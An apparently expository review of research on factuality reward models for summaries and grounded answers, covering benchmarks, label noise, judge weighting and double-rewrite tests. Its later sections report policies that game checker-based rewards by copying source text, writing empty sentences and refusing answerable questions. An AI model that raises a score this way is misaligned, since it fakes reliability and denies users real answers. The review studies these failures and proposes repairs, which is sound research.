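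Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger causal effects. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.26 across the 64 components of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.03 for a second model, ArmoRM. On a helpfulness example, the largest contributions in the Skywork model came from the last three layers, while the largest effects came from the first two. Replacing an early component disturbs everything after it, whereas other parts of the network can compensate when a late one is replaced. Nadaf tested only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact figures mean little.

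This doesn't refute BiasReducer, because one can calculate exactly how changing the head changes the score, and Liu and colleagues measured the result. But it is a reason not to conclude that the model has stopped using length. Earlier layers may already have mixed length into the features the head uses to score quality, and editing the head can remove only the part that lies along the chosen direction.

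Nadaf extracted directions for several concepts from contrasting examples and added each to the Skywork model's internal state. Adding "confidence" raised the reward, and adding "hedging", nearly its opposite, raised it by almost as much. The two directions probably share something other than confidence or hedging. Nadaf also found that the directions for four dimensions of quality overlapped heavily in that model, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.92. If a reward responds equally to two directions with a cosine of 0.9, completely removing one cuts its response to the other by 90%.

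Nadaf left open whether the effects of editing the reward model's head would carry over to a policy trained against the edited model. BiasReducer's runs suggest that they can for verbosity and sycophancy, at least in two small policies.

### Specific summaries can be wrong in more ways

Padding can make a summary longer without changing its facts. Specificity is harder to separate from factuality. Any source that supports "The council will close the Mill Road library in March" also supports "The council will close a library", so a consistent fact-checker can never give the vaguer sentence a lower probability of being supported. If the source supports both, a perfect checker would give each a probability of 1. But if a checker gives a probability of 0.97 to each of three independent details, a summary with all three scores 0.91 and a summary with one scores 0.97, so the score favours the vaguer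 summary even though every detail is right.

The same relation appears in the summaries themselves. If each claim a model makes has a 95% chance of being right, a summary with three claims has an 86% chance of being free of errors, and one with ten claims has a 60% chance. So among ordinary summaries, those with fewer errors will tend to have fewer details, no matter how accurate the labels are. This helps explain why the entailment rewards that Roit and Eisenstein and their colleagues used led to shorter summaries with fewer specifics.

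Crome's example has the opposite problem. Gemini listed leaving out key details among the things that lower accuracy, so its more accurate rewrite added some. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to give more detailed answers higher accuracy scores. Mishra and colleagues also counted omissions as errors, so their edits to hospital summaries had the same problem.

A developer who can verify every claim could build comparisons that cover every combination of specificity and faithfulness. A detailed faithful summary would tie with a vague faithful one, and each would beat any summary containing an error, whether detailed or vague. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would give specificity no weight. But a policy trained against it would still gain by being vague, because each detail it adds could be wrong and would earn no reward if right.

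Details therefore need a value of their own, and whoever sets it has to decide what readers want. For example, Liu, Ni and colleagues paired hospital summaries using a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a supported claim and −3 for a contradicted one. If $p$ is the chance that a claim is right, including it raises the expected score when $p-3(1-p)>0$, or when $p$ is above 75%. If the only risk is the half-point penalty for a claim that the records don't address, the threshold drops to 33%.

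## Testing whether a reward model measures factuality and nothing else

A reward model for factuality has to pass two tests: its score should drop when a summary contains errors, and stay the same when only the length, tone or wording changes. Both tests are needed because a useless model that gives every summary the same score passes the second, and a model that rewards length can pass the first if the two summaries in each pair are equally long. Rewarding such other qualities is common, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found published factuality rewards that credit length, format or brevity instead of factuality.

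### What data the tests need

Testing a reward model's sensitivity to factual errors requires pairs of summaries that differ in only one fact, with labels that someone has checked against the source. The chat part of RM-Bench is close to this. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it as 129 prompts, each with a good answer from GPT-4o and a worse one made by injecting factual errors into that answer. A test set also needs errors that summarisers made on their own, because a reward model that detects planted errors may miss natural ones.

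A reward model that measures only factuality should give the same score to two summaries that make the same claims at different lengths or in different styles. Neither summary is more factual, so the test measures the gap between their scores instead of accuracy. The average gap can hide an effect of length or style. For example, if padding raises the score by 1 for half of the summaries and lowers it by 1 for the other half, the average gap is zero even though padding changes every score.

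Since a score means nothing by itself, the developer has to compare the gaps from both kinds of pair. These scores for the library report are invented:

| Change to a faithful summary | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "March" becomes "May" | Sensitivity | −1.2 |
| "Mill Road" becomes "Park Street" | Sensitivity | −0.3 |
| Same claims, reworded | Indifference | −0.1 |
| Same claims, ten more words | Indifference | +0.5 |

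This reward model lowers the score for both errors, so it would get 100% on the sensitivity pairs. But adding ten words of padding raises the score more than naming the wrong library lowers it. If the effects are additive, a padded summary that names the wrong library scores 0.2 higher than the short faithful one.

The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. The same test for summaries could use several faithful versions and several unfaithful ones.

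### Why one rewrite is not enough

A language model can make indifference pairs by rewriting summaries, for example to make each one longer, but the pairs can mislead if the model changes anything else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review full of typing errors, which a reward model scored at −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to rewrite the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. The corrections caused the whole 2-point increase, but comparing the two versions would wrongly attribute it to removing the opening vowel.

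Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right result, an effect of zero.

For each answer $i$, let $\tilde y_i^{1}$ be the rewritten version that has the attribute and $\tilde y_i^{0}$ the rewritten version that lacks it. One of these is the first rewrite and the other is the rewrite of that rewrite, depending on whether the original had the attribute. The estimated effect of the attribute on the reward $R$ is

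$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[R(x_i,\tilde y_i^{1})-R(x_i,\tilde y_i^{0})\Big]$$

The original answers do not appear in the formula at all.

Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.2 to a summary's score for being long and 0.7 for polished wording. The original summaries are unpolished, and the rewriter polishes every summary it rewrites.

| Original | Its score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, two rewrites |
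|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.9 (long) | 1.7 (short) | 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9 | 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2 |
| Long | 1.2 | 1.7 (short) | 1.9 (long) | 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 | 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2 |

In both rows, rewriting twice gives the right answer and rewriting once does not. The two single-rewrite errors cancel if exactly half of the originals are short, but if 70% are short, the single-rewrite estimate is $0.7\times0.9-0.3\times0.5=0.48$, more than twice the true effect of 0.2.

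How much the second rewrite matters therefore depends on the data. Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, so the errors could not cancel. As they added more, the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero. Both estimates were close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as they made long reviews more likely to be positive. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so there is little reason to skip the second rewrite.

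They also applied the method to several leading reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than double rewriting did, and they suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. But if a reward model rewards detail, and detail takes more words, a policy trained on it will still write longer answers, even though the model doesn't reward length itself.

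Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is doubtful for summaries, because the rewriter may add an unsupported remark when it lengthens a summary and delete the remark when it shortens the summary again. Suppose the invented reward model rightly takes off 0.4 for such a remark. The long version then scores 1.5 and the short one 1.7, which gives an estimated length penalty of 0.2. Someone therefore still has to check that both versions make the same claims.

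These reward models were tested for sensitivity to sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not factuality. Testing factuality with double rewriting would mean adding a factual error to a summary and then correcting it, which the rewriter can do reliably only if it has the source. Without the source, a rewriter asked to correct "May" can't tell which month is right and might write "April".

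### Factuality in RewardBench 2

The original RewardBench, on which Srivastava and colleagues measured Crome's gains, has no category for factuality. RewardBench 2 has one, with 475 prompts from real users. Each prompt comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model has to score the accurate answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the answers are ordinary model outputs, and others come from models instructed to make subtle errors. Malik and colleagues used an answer only if two language models, judging it separately, agreed.

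These are some of the scores from June 2025, in per cent:

| Model | Type | Factuality | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 82.9 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained by Malik and colleagues | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 65.7 | 77.2 |
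| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 56.8 | 64.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score but did worse on factuality than most of the trained reward models. A developer who wants a factuality reward should therefore ignore the average. Each factuality score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

A score of 83% here is better than 83% on ordinary pairs, because the accurate answer has to beat all three others. If the three comparisons were independent, 83% would correspond to about 94% on pairs. They share the same accurate answer, so they are not independent, and the real pairwise figure is probably somewhat lower.

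The more recent *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do on the factuality prompts. An 8B Skywork reward model had the highest overall score, at 78.2%.

The test also has limits that better models won't remove. The prompts have no source text, so it measures strict factuality, not faithfulness to a source. Language models supplied the labels, so a judge that shares their mistakes scores higher. A high score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well, but that reinforcement learning could produce much worse results if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

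### When the source is long

A reward model that scores faithfulness needs the source as input, and the source may run to many thousands of words. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on sources of up to 128,000 tokens. In its first test, four judges answered questions about a single document. One was right almost every time when the source was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four had fallen below 50% accuracy, and they mostly stayed there for longer sources.

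That sounds like a collapse into guessing, but guessing would give 50%, and many of the scores are far lower. These are from a broader test with pairs of answers:

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
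| Qwen3 8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 8B after training by Tang and colleagues | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

Some judges scored 0%, which is worse than guessing. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs the judges often ignored the required output format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. An ordinary reward model can't fail in this way because it always returns a number. Two ordinary reward models gained only about 2 points from Tang and colleagues' training method, partly because their accuracy was already high. The collapse therefore mostly affects judges that write out a verdict, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B avoided it at 128,000 tokens.

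On the benchmark's summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.5% and the trained Qwen3 8B scored 68.0%. But the labels for these summaries come from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A summary that matches the reference except for a wrong month would still overlap with it almost perfectly, so these scores show little about faithfulness.

The training method is more useful here than the scores. It selects the passages of a long source that matter for the judgement, has a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone, and then restores the rest of the text. When the model judges faithfulness, a finding that an answer contradicts the source would normally still hold for the full text, but a finding that it adds something unsupported might not, because the support could be in a passage the method left out.

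### Reward models and dedicated fact-checkers

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and metrics for evaluating text do much the same job, yet the two fields rarely cite each other. To show what researchers miss as a result, he tested language models on SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. He gave the models the annotators' instructions and, for each of 7,793 summaries, asked whether the article supported it.

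The models' answers had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human labels. A much older model, mT5, reached 0.59 after training on SEAHORSE's own labels. mT5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, among others, so extra reasoning was not enough to match it.

Gehrmann tested prompted judges, not reward models trained to return a score, so the result doesn't show that a trained reward model would lose to a dedicated metric. mT5 also had the advantage of learning from the same pool of annotators. The language models matched the human label in 70% to 74% of cases, while two annotators agreed with each other in only 73%. The two reasoning models agreed with each other in 89% of cases, perhaps because they share mistakes or apply a stricter standard than the annotators did. Gehrmann acknowledges that flaws in the annotations could explain part of the gap, and leaves open whether judges have caught up.

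### Whether human labels can serve as the standard

Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tests whether annotators apply that rule or accept a summary when most of it is right. Most benchmarks have only one label per summary, so the paper uses five open language models to judge each sentence separately. It then combines the verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, or the mean, which is 0.67 if two of three sentences are supported. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

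The mean might do better than the minimum simply because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences. In a faithful summary of eight sentences, the chance of at least one false flag is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. One false flag sets the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong before its errors would spoil the comparison. They checked 492 sentences by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below that limit.

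An annotator also reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fits better | Qwen3-32B, minimum | Qwen3-32B, mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
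| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The best evidence is from AggreFact-Other. If the reviewed cases are typical, about three in ten of its "faithful" summaries contain an error. HaluEval's result looks just as clear but is weaker evidence about annotators, because its errors were produced by prompting. Its labels therefore probably record how each summary was made. If so, the hidden errors are flaws in the reference summaries. On the other two benchmarks the differences are small, but Zhang and colleagues point out that small differences don't rule out faulty labels. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

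This goes further than Hu and colleagues' finding that a single invented fact made little difference to overall preferences. Here the labels were supposed to cover only faithfulness, but single errors still went unmarked.

Moving labels from one level to another, such as from summaries to sentences, can introduce errors into training data. Suppose a developer needs labelled sentences and copies each summary's label to all of its sentences. If an annotator accepted a three-sentence summary that names the wrong library in one sentence, that false sentence is marked as faithful, even though it contains the kind of error the reward model is supposed to catch. Copying an "unfaithful" label instead would mark the two correct sentences as wrong.

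Asking people to label each sentence helps only partly. When Zhang and colleagues split sentences into smaller claims on two further datasets, the human sentence labels fitted the mean of the claim scores better than the minimum, for every judge. It would be safer to collect a label for each claim and have a program apply the strict rule. This also applies to test sets, because a reward model that ignores single errors will agree with lenient labels more often than one that penalizes such errors.

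Labels for a single quality can also be noisy. *Diffusion Reward Models* examined answers that several people had rated for correctness from 0 to 4, and the ratings differed by at least 2 points for 42% of the answers.

### Noticing an error and giving it weight

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can pick the wrong summary for two different reasons. It may fail to detect the error, or it may detect the error and give more weight to something else. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call these perception and prioritisation. They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. For each judge, they fitted weights that predict its overall choice from its attribute judgements:

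$$P(\text{judge prefers A})=\sigma(b+w\cdot d)$$

Here $d$ lists the judge's verdicts on the attributes, $w$ the weight of each one, and $b$ a constant.

Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They differed much more in how they weighted the attributes. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

Factual accuracy was an exception. Judges who chose different winners agreed on which answer was more accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. This is partly because judges who disagree about accuracy are more likely to choose different winners. Still, the result suggests that differences in how judges perceive factuality are a large part of the problem. Agreement on hallucination rate, a similar attribute, was oddly high at 89.2%. The analysis counted only verdicts that stayed the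 same when the answers swapped places, so perhaps the judges gave consistent verdicts on hallucination only in obvious cases.

An accuracy figure can't show whether a reward model misses factual errors or favors detail. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate summary, the accurate summary is more detailed in 60 pairs and less detailed in 40. One reward model detects the error in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Another detects every error but still chooses the inaccurate summary in half of the pairs where it is more detailed. Both models would average 80% accuracy.

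| Reward model | Correct when the accurate summary has more detail (60) | Correct when it has less detail (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses errors | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Overvalues detail | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Both reward models score 80%, but they need different fixes. The one that misses errors needs better training examples of errors, or access to evidence, while the one that overvalues detail needs only different weights. A policy trained against the first would make mistakes that go undetected, and a policy trained against the second would include too much doubtful detail.

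To test how much new weights alone could improve agreement with reference labels, Cao and colleagues kept every attribute judgement fixed and fitted the weights to those labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. But the fitted weights need not favour the right attributes. The gain came partly from RM-Bench, where differences in style reveal the labels and several judges reached near-perfect agreement. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points.

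An ordinary reward model returns a single score, without separate scores for each attribute. A developer can still choose test pairs that show whether the model misses factual errors or gives them too little weight. If the model ranks summaries correctly when they match in length and detail, it can detect the errors. If it then fails on pairs in which the inaccurate summary is longer or more detailed, it gives too much weight to length or detail relative to accuracy.

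## How models raise a factuality score without becoming more reliable

A reward model is tested on fixed pairs, but in training it scores whatever the policy writes. The policy can raise its faithfulness score by getting more of its claims right, or by writing only what is easy to support, and text copied from the source is the easiest to support. Summarisation researchers first measured how much copying contributes to such scores, and later work examined how models behave when trained on a faithfulness score.

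### Copying and faithfulness in summaries

*FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences reworded the source more heavily. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) by changing only how much already trained summarisers copied. For every copied run of $k$ words, they multiplied a summary's probability by $2^{-(k/h)^2}$. With $h=4$, a four-word run halves the probability and an eight-word run divides it by 16. Dividing by this factor instead rewards copying. For each setting, people judged whether one sentence from each of 600 summaries was consistent with its article. Rewording is measured from 0 (all copied) to 100.

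| Setting | CNN and Daily Mail: rewording | Faithful | BBC: rewording | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8% | 74.5 | 51.7% |
| No change | 17.6 | 91.2% | 80.8 | 45.3% |
| Copying penalised ($h=4$) | 43.5 | 87.0% | 84.0 | 43.7% |
| Copying penalised more ($h=2$) | 70.8 | 76.7% | 88.3 | 40.7% |

Each model's weights were the same in every row, so rewording does reduce accuracy. The two models also differed at the same level of rewording. Dreyer and colleagues estimate from the trend lines that, at a rewording score of 50, the CNN and Daily Mail model would be faithful 84.4% of the time and the BBC model 56.7%. The BBC model was trained on summaries full of unsupported facts, which probably explains much of that gap.

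Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether methods for improving faithfulness did more than increase copying. They sorted the training data for a headline-writing model into quarters by how much the reference headlines copied from the source text, then trained a separate model on each quarter with no attempt to improve faithfulness. These four control models show how faithful a summariser becomes just by learning from examples that copy more. A method improves what they call effective faithfulness only if its output is more faithful than the control's at the same level of copying. The values in the last column below come from straight lines between neighbouring control models.

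| System | Words also in the source | Faithful, by people | Control at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation (drops training examples that fit badly) | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words a fact-checker accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Neither of the two existing methods beat the control here. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the methods' gains came from copying more, but the figures don't quite show that, because moving along the control line from 76.1% to 79.6% raises faithfulness by only 0.6 points, while Loss Truncation gained 3.8 over ordinary training. The figures do show that a model trained on more extractive examples does about as well without any special method. With 200 articles per system, differences of a point mean little.

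Their proposed selector scores the outputs of all four control models with a fine-tuned version of FactCC and picks the least extractive one that passes. When human judgements replaced FactCC, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful and only 63.6% of their words came from the source, so a faithful reworded headline was nearly always available.

Fact-checking models exaggerate the advantage of copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared their scores with human faithfulness ratings and with density, which measures the length of copied runs. FactCC's scores correlated 0.36 with the ratings and 0.59 with density. For DAE, which checks the grammatical links between words one at a time, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Both models ranked about 80% of pairs of summarisers correctly, but among summarisers that were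 faithful without copying much, they ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

### What a copied sentence adds to the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied the same preference in training. Their models answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a fact-checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, classifies as supported by the passages. They trained no reward model. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

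Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ authored. Let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts, and let $\rho=n_c/n$ be the copied share. The number of accepted sentences is $n_cs_c+n_as_a$. Dividing by $n$ gives the reward, an average of $s_c$ and $s_a$ with weights $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Collecting the terms in $\rho$ turns this into

$$R=s_a+\rho(s_c-s_a)$$

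Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 95% of those it copies. An answer that is 40% copied then scores $0.80+0.4\times0.15=0.86$. Raising the copied share to 70% lifts the score to 0.905, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable than before.

The formula is just arithmetic, but it matters because $s_c$ is higher than $s_a$ in practice. In answers that Qwen3.5-9B gave before training to questions from the ASQA dataset, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. It rejected authored sentences more often for all four models and all four datasets that Pham and colleagues examined. Human labels on another set of answers gave error rates of 12.2% for authored sentences and 1.9% for copied ones, so the difference isn't an artifact of the checker. Copied sentences are safer, but their accuracy comes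 from the source and isn't evidence about the model's own writing.

### What training on the reward did

Most runs used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. All these results are for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. "Exact match" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's text, and "empty" is the share of accepted authored sentences that the checker would also accept given only the question.

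| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
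| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward became almost perfect while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole rise, because at the acceptance rates above, entirely copied answers would score about 95.8, and the trained model reached 98.9. The model had also learned to stop after a sentence or so that was especially easy to support.

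Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied after the same training. Its reward rose to 99.8, but its exact match score fell from 35.2 to 0.5. Its answers averaged under eight words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Copying is therefore one of several ways to earn this reward, though the study's title mentions only copying, the method Qwen learned.

### Each defence opened another shortcut

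The KL penalty held copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. On two harder datasets not used in training, the same policy refused about 45% of questions.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, which helps explain why the penalty didn't do more. With the $\beta=0.04$ used here, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, regardless of why it scored higher. Pham and colleagues argue from this formula that a larger $\beta$ would only reduce the gain and the use of the shortcut together. That is plausible, but they report runs only at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=0.04$.

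The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the share of copied words from the reward. This was the measured gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ in training, so copying should no longer have raised the reward. The policy instead declined to answer 64.5% of questions. Its reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported. Across all the models and test sets, nearly half of the refusals under the copy penalty were to questions that the passages at least partly answered. The Llama models mostly did not refuse but wrote shorter answers.

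The DPO runs are the closest to the synthetic comparisons discussed earlier. Pham and colleagues paired the model's own answers, labelled the one with the higher reward as better, and trained the policy directly on the pairs. Copying rose by 14.6 points. They then used only pairs in which the two answers copied almost equally and had nearly the same number of sentences. Copying still rose by 6.1 points, so matching removed more than half of the effect.

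Matched pairs don't penalise copying, just as they don't penalise length, so copying can still return if the reward favours something correlated with it. Close paraphrase is one candidate. When the researchers sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages, the checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. So an answer can win a pair by staying closer to the source, even when both answers contain the same number of copied words.

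Models can also respond to a faithfulness reward by hedging. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence and varied the weight on a faithfulness reward. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the faithfulness score from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1% and the model began to hedge. The drop in accuracy was small, and accuracy had risen slightly at lower weights, so a moderate weight did no visible harm in this case.

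### Would summarisers do the same?

The decomposition holds for any text that a fact-checker scores sentence by sentence, and the checkers that Durmus and colleagues tested also favoured copying in summaries. A summariser can also write the equivalent of the empty answer, such as "The council will close a library". These are good reasons to expect the same behaviour from summarisers, but Pham and colleagues trained only on questions and answers.

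The most direct test on summaries, by Roit and colleagues, gave a milder result. After they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on an entailment reward, the share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. Density, which increases with the length of copied passages, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the summaries used more of the article's vocabulary without reproducing long passages. On Reddit posts, density rose from 3.86 to 4.14. The models raised their scores mostly by leaving out details, and these figures support Roit and colleagues' conclusion that they did not resort to copying.

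Two differences may explain why. Their starting model had learned from BBC summaries that reword the article heavily, and every run included a KL penalty, which also kept the amount of copying steady for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A summariser that already copies a lot, trained with little KL penalty, might behave more like Qwen did under plain GRPO, but none of these studies tested that.

Copying isn't always a fault. *BLooP* (2026) steers language models towards word pairs from the source as they write a summary. It accepts less rewording in return for better faithfulness, and its human raters saw no loss of readability. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains models to copy more. With 365 training examples, it improved results on FaithEval, a faithfulness benchmark, by 12.2% to 24.5%, and it argues that copied text serves as its own evidence.

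Whether copying counts as reward hacking therefore depends on what the developer wants. A lawyer may prefer exact quotation, but a summary has to condense, and sentences copied from a report don't always make sense on their own. For example, "It blamed a fall in visits and expects to save £200,000 a year" is faithful to the library report, but the reader can't tell who "it" is. If the developer wants the model to write reliably in its own words, a score that rises because the model copies more doesn't measure progress.

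### Authored-Sentence Credit

The repair that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, keeps the same fact-checker and changes which sentences can earn anything. A sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests:

- it is authored, meaning that less than half of it is copied;
- it is not empty, meaning that the checker does not accept it from the question alone;
- the checker gives it a probability $p$ above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

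A sentence that fails any test gets zero credit. Otherwise, its credit is $1-\ln p/\ln 0.5$, where $p$ is the checker's confidence in the sentence. A sentence at $p=0.6$ gets 0.26 and one at $p=0.9$ gets 0.85, so the policy gets more credit by writing sentences with a higher $p$.

The other change concerns what training compares. Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, the number that decides how strongly training makes it more or less likely. A copied sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely along with everything around it. Of the sentences that GRPO would have moved in answers from the starting models, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, and 75.5% of the authored, non-empty ones that the checker accepted. Authored-Sentence Credit compares each sentence with all the sentences in all the answers to the same question:

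$$a_s=\frac{r_s-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_s$ is the sentence's credit, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all those credits, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take two invented answers to the question "What will happen to the Mill Road library?", with full credit for each sentence that passes:

| Answer | Sentence | Kind | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, sentence credit |
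|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March. | Copied | +1 | −1 |
| A | A change is coming to the Mill Road library. | Empty | +1 | −1 |
| A | Its staff will transfer to Park Street. | Authored, supported | +1 | +1 |
| B | Falling visits led the council to shut the library. | Authored, supported | −1 | +1 |
| B | Closing it should save £200,000 a year. | Authored, supported | −1 | +1 |
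| B | The council will sell the building. | Unsupported | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a checker accepts every sentence in answer A and two-thirds of the sentences in answer B. If each answer gets a single score, GRPO makes everything in A more likely and everything in B less likely, even though B has more useful sentences. Scoring each sentence separately would reward those useful sentences.

Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence failing any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative as long as some sentence earns credit. This holds because a failing sentence gets zero credit, the lowest possible, and the formula preserves the order of credits. The guarantee covers only failures the tests detect, so a false sentence that the checker accepts earns credit like any other. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many sentences an answer has, or stop a close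 paraphrase from counting as authored.

### How well the repair worked

Four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters were trained, and each was tested on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. The main measure was the authored error rate, the share of authored sentences that a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, rejected. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median fall in this rate was 38%, and the median rise in the number of supported authored sentences per answer was 46%. Both measures improved in every combination. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The method labelled "Sentence reward" also scores sentences separately but does not test for copying or emptiness.

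| Training | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

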